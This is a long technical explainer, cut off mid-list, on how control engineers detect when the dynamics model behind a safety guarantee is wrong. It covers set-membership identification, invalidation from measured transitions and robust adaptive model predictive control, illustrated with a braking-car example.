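# Detecting When a Safety Guarantee's Model of the Dynamics Is Wrong: Online Identification, Invalidation and Fallback

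## What a model-based safety guarantee assumes

A controller chooses what a machine does next, such as how hard a car brakes or how much torque a robot's knee applies. Many controllers now learn from data, which makes them hard to inspect, so engineers look instead for a proof that the machine as a whole will stay safe. Most such proofs start from a mathematical model of how the machine moves, and they guarantee safety only if the model fits the real machine. Tyres wear, loads shift and roads freeze, so the model can stop fitting long after the engineers finish the proof.

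Several fields offer ways to detect that failure from the machine's own measurements while it runs. They include control theory, fault diagnosis, sequential statistics, formal verification and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward.

### States, actions and dynamics models

The *state* of a system is the list of quantities that matter for what it does next, such as position and speed. The *action* is whatever the controller sets. A *transition* is one step of the system: a state, the action taken in it, and the state that followed. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial on the meeting ground of machine learning and control, write the general rule as

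x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t)),

where x is the state, u the action and w the *disturbance*, the push on each transition that the rest of the rule leaves unexplained. A *policy* is a rule for choosing u from x. A *dynamics model* is an engineer's stand-in for f: a rule that gives the next state, or a distribution over next states, from the current state and action. Engineers who want hard guarantees rarely claim to know w. They claim that it stays inside some set W, the disturbance bound. Schoellig and colleagues put modelling error into the same term as outside forces, so W has to be large enough for both.

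Engineers can also define a *model set* Θ, a collection of dynamics models, and prove safety for all of them at once instead of for a single f.

A car braking on a road of unknown grip makes a small example. Every 0.1 seconds its speed v, in metres per second, changes by the rule

v(t+1) = v(t) − 0.1·θ·u(t) + w(t).

The brake command u runs from 0 (no braking) to 1 (full braking), and θ is the braking strength in m/s². The disturbance w, from slopes, wind and bumps, stays within ±0.05 m/s per step. On a dry road θ lies between 6 and 8, so an engineer who expects dry roads chooses Θ = [6, 8]. On ice θ falls to 3, so a more cautious engineer chooses Θ = [3, 8] to cover both conditions.

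### From a model to a guarantee

A system can satisfy its safety constraints now and still be unable to avoid violating them later. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car satisfies the constraint because it has not hit anything, but no action can prevent the crash. They reserve the term *safe set* for a set of states that lies inside the constraints and that the system, under its controller, never leaves.

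The braking car's safe set depends on its stopping distance. Suppose the car travels at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. Under the dry model set, the worst case is the weakest brakes, θ = 6, with every disturbance pushing the car forwards. Full braking then reduces its speed by 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55 m/s per step, a deceleration of 5.5 m/s², so the car needs 20²/(2 × 5.5), or about 36 m, to stop. Under the wide set, the worst-case deceleration is 2.5 m/s² and the car needs 80 m.

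A *safety filter* keeps the system inside such a set. It sits between the policy and the machine, lets harmless actions through and changes the others. F-16 fighters have carried one since 2014. Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight in which a student pilot passed out in a hard turn, and the filter rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Schoellig and colleagues describe several ways to build a filter. It can look up a precomputed safe set, or search at each step for a backup trajectory that ends somewhere known to be safe. It can also use a *control barrier function*, a function h that is non-negative on the safe states, and reject any action that would make h fall too fast.

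With a model set and a disturbance bound in place, the guarantee takes this form:

If the true dynamics belong to Θ, w(t) stays in W at every step, and the system starts in the safe set, then the system never leaves the safe set.

The proof is an induction over steps. From every state in the safe set there must be an action that keeps the next state in the set for every member of Θ and every w in W. The filter allows only such actions, so every step that starts in the safe set also ends in it. In the definition of a robust control invariant set in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025), the action is chosen first and has to work for all disturbances, because the controller cannot see the disturbance before acting. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Uncertainty Sets of Linear Control Systems via Set Membership*, write the corresponding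 constraint for linear systems, with a "for all" over both the model set and the disturbance bound. They also note that if the model set is too large, the controller becomes over-cautious, like the car that must keep 80 m instead of 36, and that if the set misses the true system, the controller may act unsafely.

*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) has a version that compresses the whole condition into one number per step. The filter uses a single model f̂ and demands a margin c:

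h(f̂(x,u)) − c ≥ (1 − γ)·h(x), with γ between 0 and 1.

Let the *barrier loss* Y be the amount by which h at the real next state falls short of h at the predicted one. Then the real next value of h is at least (1 − γ)·h(x) + c − Y. As long as Y never exceeds c, h stays non-negative and the system stays safe. In the car, take θ = 7 as the single model and measure the shortfall in speed. A full-braking step ends at most 0.15 m/s faster than predicted anywhere in the dry set, but can end up to 0.45 m/s faster on ice. The controller can compute Y only after it has acted and measured the result, so any check that Y ≤ c runs at least one step late.

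When this condition does not hold, the filter can break down. In *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (2026), a filter kept the system safe at all 16 extreme combinations of its uncertain parameters. When a nonlinear model replaced the linear one, the filter still worked in a smooth test manoeuvre, but in a test with tighter actuator limits it became infeasible, meaning that no available action satisfied its constraints.

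A system can stay safe even when its model set excludes the true dynamics. For example, a car with unusually good tyres and θ = 9 lies outside [6, 8] but stops sooner than the proof requires. *LBA-CBF* (2026) filters actions against a bank of candidate dynamics, and its theorem does not require the bank to contain the true parameters. Instead, at every step, some candidate must predict the barrier value conservatively, and the filter must retain that candidate as it discards others. The theory shows that a wide enough tolerance for retaining candidates exists, but does not give its value during operation.

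### The assumptions behind one recent theorem

Actual theorems have more conditions than the schematic version. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) is a good example, because it aims to protect a learning agent when the dynamics are unknown. The system learns the dynamics with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an unknown function from data and gives an error bar for each prediction. A safety filter, which the paper calls a *shield*, chooses between the agent's policy and a simple linear backup policy. At each step, the shield predicts what would happen if the agent acted once and the backup policy then took over for up to N steps, typically 20. The predictions form a sequence of ellipsoids around the expected states. The shield allows the agent's action if all the ellipsoids lie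 in the safe region and the last lies in the *invariant set*, a region where the backup policy can keep the system indefinitely. Otherwise, the backup policy acts.

Under Theorem 4.1, a state that passes this check is recoverable, up to a small tolerance per step, with probability at least 1 − δ. Theorem 3.1 sums these tolerances over a whole run. For a 200-step cart-pole balancing task, a tolerance of 0.0001 per step adds up to 0.02, which matches the paper's lower bound of 1 − 0.02 = 0.98 for that task.

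Theorem 4.1 lists three assumptions, Theorem 3.1 adds three more, and the problem set-up adds at least two. Data from the running system could provide evidence against some of these assumptions but not others.

| Assumption | Could data contradict it? |
|---|---|
| The dynamics and the backup policy are Lipschitz: outputs change at most in proportion to inputs | Not as it stands. The theorem fixes no constant, and a finite record always fits some constant. The backup policy is linear and qualifies by construction. |
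| The Gaussian process is well calibrated: with probability at least 1 − δ, true next states lie within a multiple β of its stated uncertainty | Yes, once someone fixes β, but only in the states and actions that the system has tried |
| The true distribution of future states is close enough to a bell curve | Yes, statistically, with many runs from the same start |
| The backup policy never leaves the invariant set, whatever the disturbance | Yes. One escape is enough. |
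| The system starts in the invariant set, which lies inside the safe region | Yes, by measuring the starting state, up to sensor noise |
| Disturbances are independent draws from a bounded set known in advance | Only jointly with some model of the dynamics |
| Sensor noise is Gaussian with known variances | Statistically, and again only alongside other assumptions |
| The per-step tolerances add up to the total | No. The designer chooses them. |

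The guarantee depends most heavily on the calibration assumption. Goodall and Belardinelli support it with a known result that yields a value for β, but the formula contains a bound B on how irregular the unknown function can be, and the theorem does not supply B. Schoellig and colleagues illustrate the risk by fitting a terrain profile, h(p) = 0.01·cos(18p), from noisy measurements with a stretch of road missing. With suitable prior assumptions, the predictions across the gap had well-calibrated error bars. With the wrong basis functions or kernel settings (the kernel encodes the Gaussian process's assumptions about how smooth the function is), the predictions could be both biased and overconfident, so a badly specified model can give low uncertainty estimates exactly where its predictions are wrong.

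Goodall and Belardinelli tested the bell-curve assumption by drawing 5,000 samples for each prediction step and checking skewness and kurtosis, which measure asymmetry and the weight of the tails. In the pole-balancing task, 3 of the 22 reported steps failed. In one obstacle-avoidance task, 13 of 21 failed, including all of the last nine. They consider the deviations mostly negligible, and a test on 5,000 samples will indeed flag small ones. A more serious limitation is that the samples came from the trained Gaussian process. The test therefore shows how well a bell curve approximates the learned model's forecasts, but it does not compare those forecasts with the real system.

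At the end of training, the shielded agent had a measured safety probability of 1.000 in all ten environments, over five runs each. It violated the safety constraints early in training, which the authors attribute to a Gaussian process that was not yet well calibrated. The algorithm refits the Gaussian process at intervals but never checks whether the calibration assumption currently holds.

### Narrowing, refuting and responding

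A system can use its observed transitions for three jobs. *Identification* narrows the model set. Suppose the car brakes fully on a dry road and its speed falls by 0.72 m/s in one step. Since the disturbance is at most 0.05, θ must lie between 6.7 and 7.7, and the worst-case stopping distance at 20 m/s drops from 36 m to about 32 m. Control engineers call the set of models consistent with all the data so far the consistency set.

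*Invalidation* shows that no model in the set is consistent with the data. Suppose instead that the speed falls by 0.28. Then θ lies between 2.3 and 3.3, and nothing in [6, 8] fits. Even θ = 6, the closest value, would require a disturbance of 0.32, more than six times the bound. The measurement refutes the combination of Θ and W, but it doesn't show which one is wrong. The road may be icy, or the wheels may have crossed a patch of gravel that produced one unusually large disturbance. For the cautious engineer who began with [3, 8], the same measurement would be ordinary identification and would shrink the set to [3, 3.3].

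*Responding* means deciding what the controller does next. Refuting the dry set removes the justification for a 36 m stopping distance but does not justify a different one. The *fallback*, which is whatever takes over, needs its own assumptions about how the car now moves.

### Why a safe record says little about the model

Suppose the road freezes and the car cruises without braking. With u = 0, the term containing θ vanishes and the rule reduces to v(t+1) = v(t) + w(t), so data from ten thousand such steps, nearly 17 minutes of driving, fit the dry and icy models equally well. Gentle braking helps only a little, because at u = 0.05 the predictions for θ = 6 and θ = 3 differ by 0.015 m/s, less than a third of the disturbance bound. At full braking they differ by 0.30 m/s. Control engineers use the term *excitation* for the degree to which actions make the unknown parameters visible in the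 data, and a smooth drive provides very little of it.

An observation favours one model over another only if it is more probable under that model. While the obstacle is 100 m away, "no collision so far" is just as probable under the dry model as under the icy one, because 100 m is enough to stop in either case. Suppose the gap then closes to 50 m at a steady 20 m/s. The filter with the dry model set does not intervene, because it needs only 36 m to stop. On ice, the car needs 67 m even without adverse disturbances, so it has already left the true safe set, although it has not yet collided. If the filter waits until 36 m remain, the first hard braking step will reveal the error, but the car will still hit the obstacle at more than 13 m/s.

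The filter can also produce a clean safety record by itself. In the hardest environment Goodall and Belardinelli tested, a simulated one-legged hopping robot, the invariant set was so small that the shield overrode the agent at every step. The robot stayed upright for the full 1,000 steps and scored a safety probability of 1.000. That score reflects the backup controller, and any dynamics model that led the shield to override every action would have produced the same result.

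## Finding the models that fit the data when noise is bounded

Individual transitions can provide the strong evidence about the model that a clean safety record does not. Engineers who trust a disturbance bound W can check each candidate model against every transition and discard any model that would need a disturbance outside W to explain one. This is called *set-membership identification*, and Li and colleagues cite work on it by Bertsekas from 1971 and by Fogel and Huang from 1982.

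### The consistency set

Write f(x, u; θ) for the next state that model θ predicts when there is no disturbance. After t steps the consistency set is

Θ_t = { θ in Θ : x(s+1) − f(x(s), u(s); θ) lies in W for every s < t }.

Each transition has its own set of compatible models, and Θ_t is the intersection of all these sets with the starting set Θ.

If Θ contains the true model θ* and W contains every disturbance that occurs, then Θ_t contains θ* at every t. This is because the difference x(s+1) − f(x(s), u(s); θ*) equals the disturbance w(s), which lies in W at every step.

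The argument involves no probabilities. The disturbances may be biased, correlated with each other or chosen by an opponent, as long as each one stays in W. But the argument assumes that a single θ* generated all the data. If the road freezes halfway through the record, no single value of θ produced both halves, and the intersection can become empty, which refutes the assumptions.

Suppose the car brakes fully and its speed drops by 0.68 m/s in one step, which leaves θ in [6.3, 7.3]. If the speed drops by 0.73 m/s in the next full-braking step, that step alone allows [6.8, 7.8], so the two steps together leave θ in [6.8, 7.3]. The worst-case stopping distance at 20 m/s is 36 m before these steps, 34 m after the first and 32 m after the second. A step with braking input u gives an interval of width 1/u, so at u = 0.2 a drop of 0.15 m/s allows every θ from 5 to 10 and doesn't narrow the interval.

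### Storing the set

The car's consistency set is an interval, so two numbers describe it. A linear system with four states and two inputs has 24 unknown coefficients. If W is a box, each transition adds eight linear inequalities on those coefficients, and the consistency set is a *polytope*, a flat-sided region in 24 dimensions. Engineers can analyze it with linear programming, but Li and colleagues point out that the number of constraints grows linearly with the length of the run. At ten steps per second, an hour of data gives 288,000 inequalities, although many are redundant. Engineers therefore often replace the exact set with a simpler one that encloses it.

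| Representation | What the computer stores | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact polytope | Every inequality that still matters | Memory and computing time can grow with the run |
| Fixed-complexity polytope | Face directions chosen in advance, and one offset per face | A linear program per face at each update, and a set that keeps corners the data have excluded |
| Ellipsoid | A centre and a matrix (324 numbers for 24 coefficients) | Updates are cheap, but the ellipsoid can be much larger than the polytope inside it |
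| Zonotope (the shadow of a higher-dimensional cube) | A centre and a list of edge directions | The list grows unless the algorithm trims it, and trimming enlarges the set |

The simplest fixed-complexity polytope is a box with an interval for each parameter, and *Robust Adaptive Time-Varying Control Barrier Function with Application to Robotic Surface Treatment* (2025) starts with one. When the disturbance bound is quadratic, *Data-driven Estimator Synthesis with Instantaneous Noise* (2025) turns each transition into a quadratic matrix inequality and uses the S-lemma, a standard result for combining quadratic constraints, to approximate the intersection of the sets these inequalities define. *Online Coreset Selection for Learning Dynamic Systems* (2025) keeps the exact inequalities for only a selected part of the data and bounds how far the resulting set can be from the one that all the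 data would give.

All of these sets enclose the exact set, so they never exclude θ*, but they converge more slowly. Li and colleagues describe the convergence rates of such approximate algorithms as unknown. An enclosing set can also stay non-empty after the exact set has become empty, which delays the refutation of a wrong model.

### How fast the set shrinks

After several full-braking steps in the car example, the set depends only on the largest and smallest disturbances so far. Its upper end lies above θ* by ten times the gap between the largest disturbance and +0.05, and its lower end lies below θ* by ten times the gap between the smallest disturbance and −0.05. If the disturbance is equally likely to fall anywhere within ±0.05, the expected width after n steps is 2/(n + 1). Stopping from 20 m/s on a dry road takes about 28 full-braking steps, so the expected width is then about 0.07.

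Li and colleagues proved a version of this for linear systems, x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) + w(t) with unknown matrices A and B. Most earlier theory dealt with regression problems, where past disturbances have no influence on later inputs. In a dynamical system each disturbance pushes the state from which the next prediction starts, and the proof has to handle that correlation. The theorem makes these assumptions:

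- The disturbances are independent draws from one distribution with mean zero, and each coordinate stays within ±w_max.
- The data have enough excitation. Stack the state and action into one vector z. Whatever has happened so far, and for every direction in the space of z, the next z must have a component of at least σ in that direction with probability at least p. The vector z must also stay bounded. A controller that already keeps the system within bounds can meet the condition by adding small random perturbations to its actions.
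- The bound is tight. For every ε > 0, each coordinate of w comes within ε of +w_max with probability at least q(ε) > 0, and within ε of −w_max with at least the same probability.

Measure the set by its diameter, the largest distance between two of its members, and cut the run of T steps into blocks of m steps. The probability that the diameter exceeds δ is then at most

(T/m)·C₁·exp(−a·m) + C₂·(1 − q(b·δ))^(T/m).

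Here a and b depend on the excitation (b also on the number of states), and C₁ and C₂ grow quickly with the number of unknowns. The part with the exponential bounds the chance that some block lacks excitation. The rest bounds the chance that a badly wrong model survives even though every block has enough excitation.

The car example shows where the exponent T/m comes from. If θ* = 7, the wrong candidate 7.2 predicts a speed 0.02 m/s too low at full braking. Matching the data with this candidate therefore requires a disturbance 0.02 larger than the real one, which breaks the noise bound once the real disturbance exceeds 0.03. Under uniform noise this happens with probability 0.2 per step, so the candidate remains consistent with the data for 28 steps with probability 0.8^28, or about 0.2%. In the general proof, excitation guarantees that every block contains at least one such informative step.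 The factor C₂ appears because the proof must rule out errors in every direction and covers the directions with a finite grid to do so.

The wrong candidate fails sooner when the noise comes near its bound more often. If the disturbance follows a bell curve with standard deviation 0.01, cut off at ±0.05, it exceeds 0.03 about once in 740 steps instead of once in five. The bound is still tight in the sense of the theorem, but it would take many stops to rule out 7.2.

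When q(ε) is at least proportional to ε, as it is for uniform and truncated Gaussian noise, the theorem gives a diameter of order n_x^1.5·(n_x + n_u)²/T up to logarithmic factors, where n_x is the number of states and n_u the number of inputs.

### Comparison with least squares

The usual way to fit a linear model is *least squares*, which picks the parameters that minimize the sum of squared prediction errors. Statisticians then draw a confidence region around the estimate. In the car example with uniform noise, least squares means averaging the speed drops. The table compares the expected width of the consistency set with that of a 90% least-squares interval. The comparison favors least squares by assuming that the engineer knows the noise variance.

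| Full-braking steps | Consistency set | Least squares, 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.095 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0095 |

A hundred times more data makes the consistency set a hundred times narrower but the least-squares interval only ten times narrower. In the general theory, the bound for the set also shrinks as 1/T and the least-squares bound as 1/√T, but the bound for the set grows faster with dimension. With four states and two inputs, the dimension factor is 288 for the set and about 2.4 for least squares, where it equals √(n_x + n_u). Li and colleagues did not see this growth in the set's width in simulations with increasing dimension and suspect that it comes from the proof technique.

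In general, no method's error can shrink faster than 1/T. *System Identification Under Bounded Noise* (Zeng, Yu and Ozay, 2025) examines how well T steps of data can separate two systems whose parameters differ by ε. With Gaussian noise, the distance between the two distributions of trajectories is of order T·ε², so an accuracy of ε takes about 1/ε² steps. With bounded noise, the distance is at most of order T·ε, so at least about 1/ε steps are needed. This bound holds if the noise does not concentrate at its limits. If the car's disturbance were always exactly +0.05 or −0.05, one step of each kind would determine θ exactly.

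Zeng and colleagues also proved, for systems with one state, that the error of least squares still shrinks at a rate of 1/√T when the noise is bounded, because the method doesn't use the bound. They tried two hybrids on a simulated four-state system. One projected the least-squares estimate onto the consistency set, and the other minimised the squared error within that set. Both kept the low error of least squares when data were scarce and reached the 1/T rate as data accumulated.

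Comparing regions is more relevant to safety, because a robust controller has to allow for every model in the region. On a linearised model of a Boeing 747, Li and colleagues found that the consistency set was smaller than the 90% least-squares region and shrank faster, under both uniform and truncated Gaussian disturbances. The consistency set also gives a stronger guarantee, since it is certain to contain the true model when W is right. Some of the gap, however, reflects loose formulas for the least-squares region. In the simulations in *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Bilinear Systems Identification under Bounded Noises* (Yi, Lu and Yu, 2026), the consistency set was tighter than even the 1% least-squares region. A region that needs to contain the true model only 1% of the time should be tiny, so its size suggests that the formula has conservative constants as well as a slower rate.

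The advantage disappears when the noise has no bound. A Gaussian disturbance can take any value, so setting W to the whole real line rules out no models, while any finite W will eventually be exceeded. If the car's disturbance were Gaussian with standard deviation 0.025, the bound of ±0.05 would cover about 95% of steps, and there would be a 73% chance that at least one of 28 steps exceeds it, causing θ* to be discarded. Li and colleagues recommend least-squares confidence regions for such noise. In *Beyond Bounded Noise*, Brändle, Chatzikiriakos and colleagues (2026) bound the sample covariance matrix of the noise, a summary over many steps, instead of each disturbance. For a wide class of nonlinear systems, the resulting set contains the true parameters after finitely many samples with high probability, rather than with the certainty of the original set. They also give conditions under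 which the set converges.

### Other noise shapes and nonlinear systems

Li and colleagues assume the same limit ±w_max for every coordinate of the disturbance, but real disturbances are often larger in some coordinates than in others. *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Set Membership Estimation for Linear Systems* (Xu and Li, 2024) gives the example of a power grid in which some locations have more renewable generation than others. If the real noise is enclosed in a larger cube, the bound is no longer tight and the set of models that fit the data may stop shrinking.

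The theorem extends to any convex W. If W is a polytope and the noise is uniform or truncated Gaussian, the 1/T rate survives, because the noise only has to come close to each flat face somewhere. The bound is weaker when W is a ball, because a small slice at the edge of a ball holds very little probability. For uniform noise on a ball in n dimensions, the bound shrinks like T^(−2/(n+1)), which equals the least-squares rate at n = 3 and is slower in higher dimensions. In the paper's simulations the ball did only slightly worse than a polytope, so the bound is probably pessimistic.

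Some engineers assume a bound on the total energy of the disturbance over the run instead of its size at each step. According to *Robust targeted exploration for systems with non-stochastic disturbances* (2024), the set of models that fit the data under an energy bound does not in general shrink as the run gets longer.

The consistency set can be defined the same way for nonlinear systems, but its convergence is harder to prove. In a *bilinear* system the inputs multiply the states, as when opening a valve changes how fast a tank drains. Yi and colleagues show that about n^3.5·m^5/ε samples are enough to bring the set's diameter below ε, where n is the number of states and m the number of inputs. Their result covers systems whose states grow slowly over time, but it requires the noise to have a symmetric, single-peaked distribution.

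*Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems* (Musavi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) treats systems of the form x(t+1) = Θ·φ(x(t), u(t)) + w(t), with known nonlinear functions φ and unknown coefficients Θ. If the functions in φ are *real-analytic*, meaning that a power series represents them around every point, random inputs provide enough excitation and the set of coefficients that fit the data shrinks at the 1/T rate. Polynomials, sines and exponentials are all real-analytic. Simulations of a pendulum and a drone were consistent with this rate.

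The condition excludes functions that are flat in one region and active in another. Their counterexample is

x(t+1) = a·g(x(t) − 4) + b·u(t) + w(t),

where g(y) is exp(−1/y²) for positive y and 0 otherwise. The input stays within ±2 and the disturbance within ±1, so a system that starts at 0 never gets above 3. The term with a is zero at every step, and no amount of data narrows the range for a, although the range for b shrinks normally. An analytic function cannot behave like this, because if it is zero throughout some region it is zero everywhere.

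### When the disturbance bound is wrong

Everything so far depends on W, which engineers usually choose by judgement. A bound that is too small can discard the true model. Suppose θ* = 7 and the engineer assumes a disturbance within ±0.05, but the road is rougher than expected and the disturbance reaches ±0.08. One full-braking step with w = −0.08 lowers the speed by 0.78. The set becomes [7.3, 8], which excludes θ*. The filter then uses a worst-case stopping distance of 29 m from 20 m/s, while the real worst case is 32 m.

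The error goes undetected until the next full-braking step with a drop below 0.68, which empties the set. If the car cruises in the meantime, the filter keeps using a set that is narrower than before and wrong. The robotic surface-treatment method explicitly requires its noise limit to hold for every recorded sample, so a single outlier violates the requirement.

The bound also has to cover sensor errors. If each speed reading can be off by 0.01 m/s, the difference between two readings can be off by 0.02, so the engineer has to widen the bound from 0.05 to 0.07. The total error approaches 0.07 only when the disturbance and both sensor errors are extreme at the same time, so the set also shrinks more slowly. Li and colleagues assume exact state measurements and leave measurement noise to future work.

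A noise bound that is too large is safe but overly cautious. If the engineer assumes ±0.10 when the true bound is ±0.05, the set never becomes narrower than [6.5, 7.5], even with unlimited braking data. The worst case then combines θ = 6.5 with a push of 0.10 per step, and the planned stopping distance is 36 m, the same as with the correct bound and no data. Li and colleagues prove that, in general, the set shrinks at the same rate as before when the bound is overestimated, but towards a neighbourhood of θ* whose size is proportional to the overestimate. *Online Coreset Selection* reaches the same conclusion for its own method.

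### Learning the bound from data

An engineer who does not know the bound can try to estimate it by computing the largest disturbance that each model needs to explain the data, then taking the smallest of these values. With the two speed drops from earlier, 0.68 and 0.73, the best model is θ = 7.05 and the estimated bound is 0.025.

This estimate can never exceed the real bound, because the true model explains the data with disturbances within that bound. It approaches the real bound as data accumulate, and did so very quickly in simulations by Li and colleagues, but at any finite time it is likely to be too small. Using it directly as W would shrink the car's set to the single value 7.05 and probably exclude the true value. Li and colleagues therefore add a margin that shrinks at the rate 1/T and use the sum as the bound. They call this method UCB-SME, for upper confidence bound and set-membership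 estimation.

The method keeps the 1/T rate, but its bound on the set's diameter is worse by a factor of √n_x. The set contains the true model with a chosen probability instead of certainty. The size of the margin also depends on how well the inputs excite the system and how often the noise comes near its limits. The engineer no longer has to know the noise bound but does need to know something about how the noise is distributed near it.

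UCB-SME has another drawback for monitoring. It always chooses a bound large enough for some model to fit, so the set of fitting models is never empty. Suppose the car records a drop of 0.70 on a dry road and then 0.30 on ice. The estimation step returns θ = 5 with disturbances of 0.20, a model that describes neither road.

*Set-Membership Localization via Range Measurements* (2026) has the same difficulty in locating an object from measured distances. The method assumes errors of at most 2%, but in one test a tenth of the measurements could be off by up to 50%. When no location fit the measurements within the assumed errors, an optimisation step enlarged the error bounds by the smallest amount that made some location fit. The resulting set of locations may not contain the true one. An engineer who learns the bound has to set a ceiling for it in advance if the data are still to be able to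 refute the model. With a ceiling of 0.06 for the car, the jump to 0.20 would count as a refutation.

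## Controllers that narrow their model set while running

A controller can use its consistency set as soon as it has computed one. The car that narrowed [6, 8] to [6.8, 7.3] with two braking steps can leave less room to stop, so it can drive faster under the same guarantee. Most controllers of this kind use *model predictive control* (MPC), which plans several steps ahead, applies only the first action, measures the result and plans again. Robust MPC makes the plan safe for every model in a set, and *robust adaptive* MPC also updates that set from the measurements.

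### Planning for every model in the set

An ordinary MPC plan predicts one trajectory from one model. A robust plan predicts a *tube*, a sequence of sets of states with one set for each future step. Lu, Cannon and Koksal-Rivet (2020), in *Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control*, build the tube for linear systems. At each time step the controller does the following:

1. It measures the state, which becomes the first set of the tube.
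2. It searches for N future actions and N further sets such that, from any state in one set, every model in Θ and every disturbance in W lead to a state in the next set.
3. It accepts only plans in which every state in every set satisfies the constraints.
4. It also requires that a feedback law designed in advance can hold the system in the last set, within the constraints, for every model and disturbance.
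5. It picks the remaining plan with the lowest predicted cost, applies the first action and starts again.

Suppose the car travels at 20 m/s and must slow to 15 m/s or less within ten steps. If θ were exactly 7 and there were no disturbance, braking at u = 0.72 would be enough. With Θ = [6, 8], the controller has to brake at u = 0.92, and the tube after ten steps covers speeds from 12.1 to 15.0 m/s. The middle model predicts 13.6 m/s for that plan, so planning for the whole set amounts to planning with the middle model and a limit of 13.6 m/s instead of 15, which is called *constraint tightening*. Once the set has narrowed to [6.8, 7.3], braking at u = 0.81 is enough and the tightened limit rises to 14.3 m/s.

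The car's tube widens at every step because the plan fixes the brake commands in advance. Practical schemes use actions of the form u = K·x + v, where K is a fixed feedback matrix and the controller plans only v. The feedback pushes the state back towards the centre of the tube. These schemes predict the objective using a single best-guess model from the set. A poor guess makes the plan less efficient, but the constraints still hold for every model in the set.

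### Why a next plan always exists

A controller that replans at every step might reach a state from which no plan satisfies the constraints. To rule this out, engineers prove *recursive feasibility*, which means that if such a plan exists at the first step, one exists at every later step. Lu and colleagues prove this by reusing the previous plan.

Suppose the controller found a plan at time t with planned inputs v₀, …, v_{N−1} and sets X₀, …, X_N. It applies the first input. The candidate plan for time t + 1 consists of v₁, …, v_{N−1}, followed by one step of the feedback law alone, and its tube is X₁, …, X_N, X_N. This candidate meets all the requirements:

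- The newly measured state lies in X₁, because X₁ contains every state that a model in Θ_t and a disturbance in W could have produced, and the true model and the real disturbance are among them.
- Each set still leads into the next. This was true for every model in Θ_t, and Θ_{t+1} lies inside Θ_t.
- The sets themselves have not changed, so their states still satisfy the constraints.
- The feedback law holds the system in X_N for every model in Θ_t, and therefore for every model in Θ_{t+1}.

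The candidate is rarely the best plan, but it guarantees that the search finds a feasible one. By induction, the controller has a plan at every step, and the system never violates its constraints.

If the set can grow, the premise that Θ_{t+1} lies inside Θ_t fails. The measured state still lies in X₁, but the later sets may not contain every state the added models could produce. In the example, the car plans to brake at 0.81 for ten steps under [6.8, 7.3]. If the set widens to [6.6, 7.5] after the first step, the remaining nine steps end at 15.1 m/s in the worst case, which is above the limit. The car can still correct this by braking a little harder. If the limit had been 13.7 m/s, which full braking could only just guarantee at the start, no feasible plan would remain after the set widened.

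A set that encloses the exact consistency set can extend outside the enclosing set from the previous update. Köhler, Andina and colleagues (2019), in *Linear robust adaptive model predictive control*, use a cube in parameter space as the enclosing set. Several cubes of the same size can enclose the consistency set, and some extend outside the previous cube, so the algorithm ends each update by moving the new cube inside the old one. The tube follows the trajectory of the model at the cube's centre, so moving the centre shifts the trajectory. Köhler and colleagues prove that the new tube still lies inside the old one, because the smaller cube makes the tube thinner by at least as much as the trajectory shifts.

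### What adaptation gained and what it cost

Köhler and colleagues simulated a weight on a spring, with stiffness between 0.5 and 1.5 and damping between 0.1 and 0.3. The controller had to move the weight back and forth between positions 0 and 1 while keeping it between −0.1 and 1.1. The adaptive controller tracked these targets clearly better than the same controller with a fixed model set, though the improvement is shown only in a plot, without a number. It needed about 2% more computing time. The test favoured adaptation because the true stiffness and damping lay at a corner of the initial set, as far as possible from its centre.

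Most of the computing cost comes from robustness rather than adaptation. Köhler and colleagues compared several ways to compute a tube for the same planned trajectory:

| Method | Optimisation variables | Inequality constraints | Tube size at the end of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, no tube | 14 | 84 | – |
| Simplified bound on the uncertainty | 30 | 336 | 2.48 |
| Their method | 30 | 1,092 | 0.87 |
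| Tube with adjustable faces | 266 | 1,092 | 0.83 |
| Tube of fixed shape with detailed propagation | 18,173 | 18,228 | 0.75 |

The last method has about 600 times as many variables as theirs and makes the tube 14% smaller. They stress that such trade-offs depend heavily on the problem.

Lu and colleagues tested their controller on a system with two states and three unknown parameters. In one long run, the parameter set shrank to 30% of its original size after one step and 18.5% after five, but was still at 11.1% after 500. It fell to 1.5% after 1,000 steps and 0.25% after 5,000. As the set shrank, the region in which a plan may end grew, so the controller had more freedom in choosing plans as well as a more accurate model.

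### Cautious controllers stop learning

The set shrinks fastest at the start because the controller is moving the system towards its target. Once the system arrives, the controller barely acts, so the data contain little excitation. The controllers of Lu and colleagues measure excitation with a matrix D, which gives the change in the next state for a unit change in each parameter. They sum DᵀD over a window of steps and take the smallest eigenvalue, so the least excited parameter determines the result. For the car, D is −0.1·u and the measure is the sum of 0.01·u². Five full-braking steps give 0.05, five steps at u = 0.2 give 0.002, and cruising gives zero.

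A controller can include this measure in its planning. Lu and colleagues subtract γβ from the cost function, where β is a lower bound on the plan's excitation and γ sets the importance of learning relative to control. With γ = 1,000, the parameter set shrank to 16.6% of its original size after 100 steps, compared with 18.3% without the term. Adding the term increased computing time from 0.307 to 0.337 seconds per step. An older method that requires a fixed amount of excitation took 0.947 seconds per step and left 18.5%. It had to solve the problem a second time whenever the requirement could not be met.

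Rewarding excitation in the plan does not guarantee it in practice, since a controller that replans at every step can keep postponing the informative action. Lu and Cannon (2022), in *Adaptive robust predictive control with sample-based persistent excitation*, address this with a check after each optimisation:

1. The controller computes its usual robust plan.
2. It also builds a reference plan by shifting the previous plan one step and adding a small random input at the end. The tube's terminal set allows for such inputs, so the reference plan is safe too.
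3. It draws 20 random combinations of a model from Θ_t and a sequence of disturbances from W, and simulates both plans under each.
4. It computes the lowest excitation that each plan achieves across the samples, within a window of five steps.
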